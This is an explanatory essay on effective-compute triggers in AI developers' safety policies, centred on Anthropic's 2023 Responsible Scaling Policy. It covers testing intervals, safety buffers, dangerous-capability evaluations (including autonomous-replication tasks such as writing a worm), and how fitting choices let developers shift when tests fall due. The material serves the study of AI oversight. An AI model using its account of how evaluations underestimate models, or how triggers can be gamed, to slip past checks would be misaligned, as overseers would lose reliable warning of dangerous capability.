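# Effective-compute triggers in AI developers' safety policies, and what they show about a legal standard

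## What effective compute is and what a legal trigger needs

Effective compute measures the size of an AI training run, counting better methods as well as the number of calculations. It is the number of calculations that a fixed older method would have needed to produce an equally good model. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote the measure into its voluntary safety policy, which required the company to test its models for dangerous abilities at each fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar rules. Anthropic redefined its trigger in 2024, and its 2026 policy no longer uses effective compute.

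Lawmakers have mostly relied on a raw count of calculations, with no adjustment for method. As methods have improved, that count has become a worse guide to what models can do, and effective compute looks like an obvious replacement. Whether it would work in a statute depends largely on practical matters, such as who measures it and against what baseline. Developers' own policies are the main source of experience with these matters.

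### Training compute, the stages of training, and loss

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual kind of computer arithmetic). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed would need about a year to reach 10^26, a figure used in several AI rules.

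Developers can work out a training run's total compute before it starts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This unadjusted total is the run's raw compute.

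Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other techniques mostly harness what it has produced. Post-training covers everything that improves the model afterwards, including fine-tuning on selected examples, reinforcement learning (in which the model receives rewards for good answers), and the tools, prompts and supporting software people build around the model.

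Post-training used to take little compute compared with pretraining. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, although post-training as a whole could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Post-training's share of compute has since grown. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and describes how developers have come to rely on reasoning-focused post-training, synthetic data and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

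The standard measure for the first stage is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts held-out text (text it did not see in training). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. Some researchers instead quote perplexity, which expresses the same information differently (here it would be 10). Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it does not measure what a model gains in that stage.

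What makes loss useful for a trigger is its regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, over eight orders of magnitude. A more general version of the formula, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets it out, is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. The exponent α is small. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found about 0.05 (with no floor in their version), which means that four times the compute lowers the loss by only about 7%. The reverse also holds, and it matters for anyone who wants to turn loss back into compute: with that exponent, a 1% error in the loss becomes an error of about 22% in the compute. Nor is the curve a law of nature. *From Approximation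 to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model, with slopes that differ from one experimental setting to another.

### From raw compute to effective compute

Suppose a developer knows the curve for last year's training method and trains a new model with a better one. The new model reaches some loss, and the old curve shows how much compute the old method would have needed to get there. That amount is the new model's effective compute. Dividing it by the compute that the developer actually used gives the efficiency factor, so

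effective compute = raw compute × efficiency factor.

A baseline model, for example, might use 1 × 10^25 FLOP and the next model 2 × 10^25, with methods three times as efficient. The old methods would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to match the new model, so effective compute has risen sixfold while raw compute has only doubled. A rule that called for tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute would require testing the new model, but the same rule based on raw compute would not.

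An effective-compute figure depends on the older method used as the reference and on the measure of performance, so Heim and Koessler speak of, say, four times the effective compute relative to GPT-4's test loss. The efficiency factor can also change with the size of the run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function of compute rather than a single constant. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures in which one design change yields a gain of 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

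The idea of effective compute is older than the safety policies. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44. They also observed that gains from more computing and gains from better algorithms multiply. The number of operations in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective training compute grew 7.5 million-fold, with better algorithms contributing the remaining factor of 25.

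For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites later estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. Even if a developer never enlarged its training runs, its effective compute would rise fourfold in about 15 months at the low end of that range and in about four months at the high end.

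### Why developers wanted a measure that counts methods

A frontier developer's safety policy is a voluntary public document in which a company at the leading edge of AI states which model abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will look for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) dealt with catastrophic risks, which the company defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. The policy set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model would reach one of these thresholds if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

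Thorough tests for such abilities take time and often require extra training of the model, so a developer cannot run them every day. If it runs them too rarely, it may train a model well past a threshold before anyone notices. The policy therefore needed a measure that was easier to track and would show when a model had changed enough to need testing again. Raw compute would have been the simplest measure, but it does not count better algorithms, and a model that gains abilities through them is as dangerous as one that gains the same abilities through a bigger training run. Anthropic made this point in a footnote that defined "scaling" as increasing the capabilities of AI systems by either route.

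### Levels and ratios

Triggers come in two forms. A level trigger is a fixed number, such as 10^26 operations, and a model is either above or below it. A ratio trigger goes off when a quantity has risen by some multiple, such as four, since the last test. Developers' policies used ratios, while most laws use levels.

A fixed amount of raw compute produces more capable models as methods improve. With efficiency tripling each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below a 10^26 threshold. *The Closing Window* concludes that the threshold must come down if dangerous models can be trained below it. Heim and Koessler are more cautious about lowering it. They regard the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall, since society may also get better at handling models of a given ability. They also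 note that a lower threshold covers smaller developers, for whom compliance is a heavier burden. Another option they describe is a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one always set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model to date.

A ratio in effective compute does not become outdated in this way, because better methods raise the measured quantity. It also suits a quantity with no natural zero point, since the developer only needs to compare a model with its own previous one. Heim and Koessler give a historical growth rate for raw compute of fourfold a year. If that rate holds and the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, effective compute rises about elevenfold a year, and a developer reaches a fourfold trigger roughly every seven months.

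A ratio does not show a developer's absolute level of compute. A student who goes from 10^20 to 4 × 10^20 operations has made the same fourfold increase as a leading company that quadruples its compute, and a new company has no earlier model to compare with. A law based on ratios would therefore still need an absolute threshold of some kind to determine whom it covers. That threshold could be set in effective compute, but the law would have to name a reference method and keep it fixed, and everyone subject to the law would need to know how that method performs at different scales.

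### Six tests of a workable trigger

Heim and Koessler drew up a list of features that make a measure useful to regulators, and concluded in 2024 that effective compute suited companies' internal use but not yet regulation. Their list includes how closely a measure follows the cost of training, which bears more on whom a law should cover than on whether a trigger functions. Without that item, and with two requirements that any legal duty brings with it, there are six tests:

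1. The law can define the measure in advance.
2. The developer can compute it in time to act on it.
3. An outsider can reproduce the result.
4. The measure is hard to game.
5. It tracks dangerous ability.
6. The result leads to a definite duty.

Even raw compute needs a definition. The EU AI Act's recitals include operations used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. Effective compute also requires choosing an older method for comparison, a performance measure and when to measure, and Heim and Koessler found no agreement on the last two. Loss changes smoothly with compute but is only distantly related to real-world effects. Scores on practical tasks are closer to what a regulator cares about but can jump suddenly.

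Raw compute is easier to use as an early trigger because a developer can estimate it from its plans before training, whereas effective compute depends on how well the model turns out. Where loss is the measure, a developer could still have a fair estimate of effective compute midway through training, because Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the loss much later in the run. An effective-compute duty that applied before training began would still rest on a forecast.

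Effective compute is much harder for an outsider to check than a count of operations. A cloud company can check how many operations a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. To check effective compute, an inspector would need the model, the held-out text and the old method's curve, all of which developers guard closely. Comparing companies is harder still, because different datasets and different tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens) give different scores, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

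Raw compute is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts its operations generally gets a weaker model. An efficiency factor leaves more room for judgment. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a model learns, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in the models' final performance. They had no motive to skew the result, but a developer that wanted to delay an expensive test would. A factor of four is the full interval between tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

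The case for effective compute depends on the fifth test. Compute correlates only loosely with loss, as does loss with ability, and ability with risk. Heim and Koessler argue that effective compute based on loss is no better a guide to risk than training compute. That seems too harsh, because loss reflects better pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses, and their own ranking of measures places loss above training compute. Neither measure captures what happens after pretraining. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways a model can become more capable with little or no extra training compute, including letting it reason for longer when it answers, and fine-tuning, which typically uses under 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

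How much a rule can require of developers depends on how good its measure is. Heim and Koessler would have a crude measure trigger only lighter obligations, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and would base the choice of safeguards on the test results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise holds that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. A duty to test can still be definite if the rule specifies which tests the developer must run, by when, and whether training or release may go ahead in the meantime.

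## The fourfold trigger in Anthropic's 2023 policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was in force from 19 September 2023 until Anthropic replaced it on 15 October 2024. Its evaluation protocol, about three pages long, specified when the company had to test its models and what would happen to training if a test gave a worrying result.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real power to cause a catastrophe. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level had rules for releasing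 a model, as well as containment measures, mainly security against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters). Anthropic had to have the containment measures ready before it trained a model of that level, so it needed to know during training how close a model was to the next level.

### When tests fell due

Anthropic committed to testing its models for the next level's abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to testing them every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning, tools and similar sources.

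Suppose the company last tested a model at 1 unit of effective compute and now starts a run that will end at 20 units. The company must test when the run passes 4 units and again when it passes 16. If the run ended at 10 units instead, the finished model would have only 2.5 times the effective compute of the model tested at 4, so the fourfold trigger would not require another test. The finished model would still be tested within three months, under the quarterly schedule.

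The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. In practice, Anthropic would track how the model's capabilities scaled, for example by measuring cross-entropy loss on a test set, the loss described in the previous section. This example does not quite match the definition, because better fine-tuning raises effective compute as defined but does not change pretraining loss. Anthropic also did not specify the test set or the date from which improvements counted. The quarterly trigger covered part of this gap, because it applied regardless of the loss.

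The three-month trigger would also have prompted more tests than the fourfold one during steady growth. At the rate worked out earlier, about elevenfold a year, effective compute rises only about 1.8 times in three months. The fourfold trigger mattered most when effective compute jumped, as it does when a developer starts a training run much larger than its last one. Anthropic extended the three months to six in 2024 because, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reports, quarterly testing left teams too little time to improve the tests.

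### The arithmetic of the buffer

Anthropic designed its tests to raise the alarm at a somewhat lower level of ability than the one it was worried about, to limit overshooting between tests. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer between the two levels. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in May 2024 that the dangerous abilities were red lines and the alarms were yellow lines, placed well short of them.

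Let A be the effective compute at which a model first raises the alarm. With a sixfold buffer, the dangerous level is 6A. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below A and finds nothing, so the next test falls due just below 4A. That test raises the alarm, and the model is still 6/4 = 1.5 times short of the dangerous level. In general,

remaining margin = safety buffer ÷ growth since the last clear test

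and a margin below 1 means that the model is already dangerous when the alarm goes off. These are the worst cases for several combinations:

| Safety buffer | Growth since the last clear test | Position at the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | 4x | 1.5 times short of the dangerous level |
| 6x | 8x (a late test) | 1.33 times past it |
| 3x | 4x | 1.33 times past it |
| 6x | 2x | 3 times short of it |
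| 3x | 2x | 1.5 times short of it |

A buffer that is really threefold fails only if the last clear test fell between 0.75A and A, because the model is then past the dangerous level at the next test. If the last clear test was equally likely to fall anywhere in the fourfold interval below A on a logarithmic scale, the chance of failure is about one in five. When the buffer fails, the developer will have followed its own rule exactly and had no sign of a problem until the alarm went off.

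The factor of 1.5 also has to cover the time testing takes, since Anthropic meant training to continue during the tests. How much time the factor allows depends on the run. For example, a 90-day run at constant speed might end at 12A when the previous model was just below A. If effective compute grows in step with the operations performed, the test falls due on day 30 and the model reaches the dangerous level on day 45. That leaves the company 15 days to prepare the model for testing, run the tests and decide. In a slower run, the same factor might allow months. Joseph said that a gap of one week of training would be "really scary", and that Anthropic had in practice set the alarms early enough to leave time to adjust.

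### Testing a half-trained model

Tests in the middle of a training run are less reliable than tests of a finished model. A partly trained model has not yet been fine-tuned, a process that can be slow and expensive, so it may fail tasks that the finished model can do. Anthropic also warned that performance might not rise in proportion to compute partway through a run. It planned to fine-tune the unfinished model for the tests and rely on the buffer to cover the remaining error. It expected to adjust the difficulty of the tasks as it learned more, and at high safety levels it might fully fine-tune the model even for interim tests.

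Underestimating a model also uses up part of the buffer. If a test makes a model appear to have half its real effective compute, an alarm meant for A goes off at 2A, and the sixfold buffer shrinks to threefold. After a full fourfold interval, the growth during testing multiplied by the underestimate must stay below 1.5. Joseph said weak elicitation was one way the scheme could fail, since a little more effort might have got the model through the test, and he wanted the company's best researchers working on the problem.

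ASL-3 covered any model that could do the dangerous things either immediately or after further post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost. Anthropic wanted to judge what someone who stole the weights could get out of them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore did not count in its favour, because a thief could almost certainly undo it within that 1%. Anthropic did not explain why it chose 1%, but the figure fits the practice of the time, when pretraining took perhaps 99% of the compute in many cases, according to Joseph. For a run that cost $100 million, a figure the interviewer had heard for frontier models, the limit would be $1 million. Post-training takes a larger share today, so 1% covers much less of what developers do to a model after pretraining.

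The limit on cost does not protect against better techniques that appear later. Anthropic promised to test with the best elicitation it knew of at the time, but a released or stolen model keeps improving as people find better prompts and tools. Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training as a whole yields a gain worth five to twenty times the training compute. The low end of that range is slightly smaller than the sixfold buffer, and the high end is more than three times as large. Only gains made after the test use up the buffer, but nobody can know in advance how large those will be.

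Anthropic applied the buffer in its tests for autonomous replication. It listed five sample tasks, including writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, and planned to choose tasks that a human expert could finish in two to eight hours. A model had ten tries at each task, with a computing budget of about $1,000 a try, and needed only one success to pass. (A model that succeeds on one try in ten would pass a given task about 65% of the time.) A model set off the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks, or three of the five samples.

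Anthropic said it implemented the safety buffer through this 50% mark. The mark measures the share of tasks passed, while the buffer is a multiple of effective compute. To show that the mark lay six times below the dangerous level, the company would have needed to know how the pass rate rises with effective compute and at what point real danger begins. In a comment on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, an outside reader could only guess that the yellow lines were meant to sit at least sixfold below the red ones. METR (2024), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, listed the ability to describe a safety buffer among the advantages of a good continuous measure. It also gave many reasons why such a measure is hard to build, including uncertainty about which abilities a given kind of harm requires. Anthropic later found that it could not establish the buffer.

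The problem was worse for autonomy, because the policy defined ASL-3 by the same 50% success rate as the alarm. On a literal reading, a model that only just sets off the alarm is already an ASL-3 model, so there is no buffer before that level. Any margin must lie between ASL-3 and a model that could survive in the real world. Anthropic did think such a margin existed, since it considered ASL-3 models unlikely to persist outside the laboratory.

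### What happened after an alarm

If the containment measures for the next level were already in place, Anthropic would make sure they were active and carry on training. If they were not, it would pause training and analyse whether the model was really close to the next level or the test had been too cautious. The policy dealt with four outcomes:

- The test was too cautious, meaning that the buffer was larger than sixfold and the model was not close to the next level. Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before it resumed training.
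- The model was close to the next level. Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level in the policy and put its containment measures in place.
- The model had already passed the next level during training. Anthropic would lock down access to the weights immediately and convene people including the chief executive and the head of information security, who would decide whether the danger justified deleting them. After a detailed review of the failure, it would change the policy, for example by requiring more frequent tests.
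- A model already in use turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, and could in fact pass them. Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawal unnecessary. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly.

These duties are definite for a voluntary policy. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments.

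The buffer was supposed to prevent the third outcome. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer said he did not recall the policy mentioning deletion, Joseph answered that the idea was to never train such a model, and that the company would have to think about deleting one if it trained one by accident.

The first outcome leaves the most room for judgment. To find that a buffer was larger than sixfold, Anthropic would have to estimate the distance to the dangerous level, which its tests could not measure, and it would have to do so while an expensive training run was paused. An amendment needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members and has no financial stake in the company. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped to develop the idea of such policies,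 wrote that he thought this much better than nothing but wanted effective independent oversight. Joseph defended the option of rewriting a test, because a test might turn out to be easy for reasons unrelated to danger. He also accepted that the policy relied heavily on good faith inside the company, and said that strict requirements would ultimately need regulation.

### The grounds for four and six

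Anthropic did not justify either the fourfold interval or the sixfold buffer, which it said only that it had "aimed" for. It explained only that the buffer was larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. It did explain other figures in the same document. The $1,000 budget was roughly the cost of a human expert for eight hours, and one success in ten was enough because a model that good could probably be improved easily.

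People close to the drafting gave their judgments of the scheme but no derivation of it. Christiano put the probability that the alarm would come before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%, while calling the tests "extremely rough and preliminary". Beth Barnes, whose group (then ARC Evals, now METR) had helped draft the elicitation method, basically agreed, but said the details mattered to her, including the low success rate needed for a pass and the budget for each task. She also invited critics to argue that fourfold intervals were too large and that a model could exceed the intended limits between tests. Christiano's estimate concerns an irreversible catastrophe, which lies well beyond ASL-3, so it is not evidence that a factor of six was the right distance between the alarm and ASL-3.

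The tolerances were small when measured in loss. With the exponent that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found, the whole sixfold buffer corresponds to a fall in loss of about 9%, and the spare factor of 1.5 to about 2%. A developer that misjudged the loss by 2% could use up that spare factor without noticing.

The arithmetic also assumes that dangerous ability grows gradually with effective compute. If an ability appears suddenly, a model can go from showing no dangerous ability in tests to being dangerous within one interval, and a buffer measured in compute gives no warning. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), and a commenter on that post listed continuity among the scheme's basic assumptions. Joseph acknowledged that sudden jumps could make the policy fail.

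A larger buffer would have allowed for more error, but it would have triggered the alarm when models were further from danger. At elevenfold growth a year, a sixfold buffer already triggers it about nine months early. ARC Evals (now METR), which advised Anthropic on the policy, warned in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that researchers might be unable to build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. A developer that had to pause for alarms it thought were false would have good reason to rewrite the tests.

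Testing at shorter intervals adds margin without changing the warning threshold. For higher safety levels, where the risks are greater, Anthropic suggested that it might test at every twofold rise in effective compute, or use a more conservative buffer to allow for progress in post-training and elicitation. With a sixfold buffer, testing at twofold rather than fourfold intervals doubles the worst-case margin from 1.5 to 3, but also doubles the number of tests over a 64-fold rise from three to six. Joseph said that the main burden of testing was staff time. OpenAI chose the twofold interval for its policy a few months later.

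## How a fourfold increase is measured

Whatever interval a developer picks, it has to calculate the ratio of a new model's effective compute to that of the last model it tested. Anthropic called this ratio K in the May 2025 version of its policy. The calculation relies on a curve fitted to other models, most of them much smaller.

### Running the curve backwards

The developer first freezes the baseline method, meaning the model's architecture, the training text, the training settings and the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. It then trains a series of small models this way, each with perhaps ten times the compute of the one before. Runs at a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the full size together take only about 1.1% of the full run's compute. The developer measures every model's loss on the same held-out text and fits the curve from the first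 section, written here with E for the floor:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

As before, L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. E is the floor on the loss, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. The difference L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

Next, the developer measures the new model's loss on the same text and asks how much compute the baseline method would have needed to reach it. Rearranging the curve gives

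C = (A ÷ (L_new − E))^(1/α)

and dividing this by the baseline model's compute, which follows from its own loss in the same way, gives

K = ((L_old − E) ÷ (L_new − E))^(1/α)

where L_old is the baseline model's loss and L_new is the new model's. A cancels out. The new model's operation count does not appear either, so the developer need not know how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from a bigger run.

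Suppose the reducible loss falls from 0.30 to 0.28. The ratio is 1.071, and with α = 0.05 the developer raises it to the 20th power, which gives 3.97. The new model is almost exactly at the fourfold mark. Slightly different fits give quite different answers:

| Baseline curve | K | Fourfold test due? |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 4.0 | Borderline |
| α = 0.06 | 3.2 | No |
| α = 0.04 | 5.6 | Yes |
| α = 0.05, E higher by 0.05 | 5.3 | Yes |
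| α = 0.05, E lower by 0.05 | 3.2 | No |

Every row uses the same two models and measured losses but a different fit, so whether the company has a duty to test depends on the fit.

The floor also makes K more sensitive to errors in the measured loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a floor of 1.9 for its small models. With that floor, the total loss in the example falls by less than 1%, from 2.20 to 2.18, and an error of 0.001 in the new model's loss changes K by about 7%.

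A developer cannot take its exponent from the literature, because published values differ between teams. The same paper reports 0.093 for its own models, 0.092 to 0.106 for another team that used the same tokenizer and slightly different data, and 0.154 for a third team that used a different tokenizer and different data. In the example, an exponent of 0.093 would give a K of 2.1, and 0.154 would give 1.6.

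The table somewhat overstates the effect of fitting errors, because it changes one constant at a time. A fit that puts E too high will usually put α too high as well, since the curve still has to pass through the same small runs. If E is 0.05 higher and α rises to 0.06, which keeps the slope at the baseline model the same, K returns to 4.0. For a short step, K depends mainly on how much the baseline method's loss falls each time compute doubles. Here it falls by about 0.01, so a drop of 0.02 equals two doublings. Over a long step, the errors no longer cancel. If the reducible loss fell from 0.30 to 0.20 under the original constants, they would give a K of about 3,300, while the adjusted constants would give about 5,000.

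To find the slope near the baseline model, the developer needs baseline runs of nearly that size, which take the most compute. It also has to extend the curve past the largest of them. In an example from Davidson with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. According to the 2025 curve, the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. K is therefore 10, although the company has never trained anything with the 2025 methods at that size. Checking the figure directly would take more than three times as much compute as training the new model did. At the fourfold mark, where the trigger operates, the extension is shorter, but a direct check would still take four times the baseline model's compute.

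The formula also fails if the new model's loss falls below the fitted floor. No amount of baseline compute would match that loss, so K is undefined. Hernandez and Brown had a similar problem with image classifiers, where some comparisons gave an "astronomical number" with little meaning because the older method could hardly do the task.

Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, put the excess at up to a hundredfold for frontier models. Such a model has a higher loss than the same number of operations could have achieved. If the small runs and the large model follow different rules for dividing compute between model size and text, K will partly reflect that difference.

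### Test scores instead of loss

Anthropic planned to use a weighted set of datasets closer to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science, instead of general text, and called the method "an open research question". A developer could go further and use scores on practical tests. It would plot the baseline models' scores against their compute to estimate how much compute the baseline method would have needed to match the new model's score.

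*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another. This common objection does not apply to K, which needs only the ranking because it expresses the improvement in units of compute. A new marking scheme that kept all the models in the same order would leave K unchanged, at least within the range of the baseline runs. Because K measures improvement in compute, a K of 4 does not mean that the model is four times as dangerous.

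Outside that range the developer has to assume a shape for the curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an S-shaped one:

score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s depends on how widely the test's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The curve flattens near the top, so small differences in score reflect large differences in ability. Under this formula, going from 97% to 98%, which is two more correct answers on a 200-question test, takes about as much extra ability as going from 50% to 60%. Mistakes in the answer key can also cap the score below 100%, and once a model reaches that cap, further improvement doesn't raise its score. Developers therefore have to keep replacing tests, and each replacement needs a new baseline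 curve.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the shape of the curve. Suppose a new model's gain is worth eight times the compute in coding and twice the compute in science. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, K is 4.0 if the two count equally, 5.0 if coding counts double, and 3.2 if science counts double. Real models are also uneven. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on a coding test and worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models tended the other way. Tasks can also be weighted by accident. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence on their results, although the questions stay the same.

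A model may also score well because its developer trained it on the test questions or on similar material. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, compares Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, with Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge expects Llama 2 to do much better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody thinks that worth testing. Measuring loss has the same weakness, because the result depends on which text the tester chooses.

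Two measures can disagree about which method is better. Patel and Han compared the training recipes of GPT-2 and the later NeoX. At 10^19 FLOP, NeoX did worse on their set of ten benchmarks but better on held-out educational web text. They suspect the disagreement comes from noise in the benchmark scores. A company with a test due would likewise have to decide which result to believe.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use during a test changes both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. If a developer gave the new model a higher limit than the baseline models, the measured difference between them would partly reflect the higher limit.

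### Whether one efficiency factor exists

A regulator could avoid most of this work if better methods saved compute at a steady, known rate. It could then multiply a developer's raw compute by a published factor for the year, without seeing the baseline curve. Researchers outside the companies have tried to estimate such a factor, but their results differ widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* is the best-known early attempt and the source of the eight-month halving time in the first section. The researchers collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They extended the loss formula so that each year of progress acted like extra parameters and extra training text, and compared about 90 versions. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to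 a yearly gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times. When they pooled the ten best versions, the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. Most versions left out the floor E because it could not be determined from the data.

The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold saving from 2014 to 2023, but the researchers reported that they observed no saving even half that large in their data. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, later described a more damaging problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The formula wrongly assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

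*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used experiments instead. The team started from a small transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and removed improvements one at a time. Most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold saving. Multiplying published gains will therefore tend to overstate an efficiency factor.

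The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The saving grew with the size of the run. The researchers projected this trend to the larger training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total saving of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that saving came from the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, both of which save more at larger scale.

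With any fixed reference method, the measured growth in effective compute therefore depends on the method chosen. The team considered a series of ever larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of two. Raw compute in notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so effective compute would grow 6.7-fold a year measured against LSTMs and 4.1-fold measured against transformers. The same models would reach a fourfold trigger about every nine months with LSTMs as the reference and about every twelve with transformers.

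The strength of this evidence is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the results as conclusive evidence against a single multiplier. It offers an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. While compute is the smaller of the two, better algorithms bring no gain, and quadrupling compute raises capability sixteenfold with no change in algorithms. Epoch AI is more doubtful, because the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP and the projection extends about five orders of magnitude further. The widening gap between the two designs was measured directly and seems reliable. The figure of 3,360 is much less reliable, and the researchers who ran the experiments say it is sensitive to the exponent they measured for LSTMs.

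Ho and colleagues replaced loss with benchmark scores. They fitted their S-shaped formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, to give every model a single ability score. To convert ability into compute, they needed to know how much ability rises with training compute when the method stays the same. They had enough data to estimate this slope for only three families of models, all from Meta. The average slope implied that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year. Using each family's slope separately gave factors of 5 for the original Llama, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. The researchers distrusted the last figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

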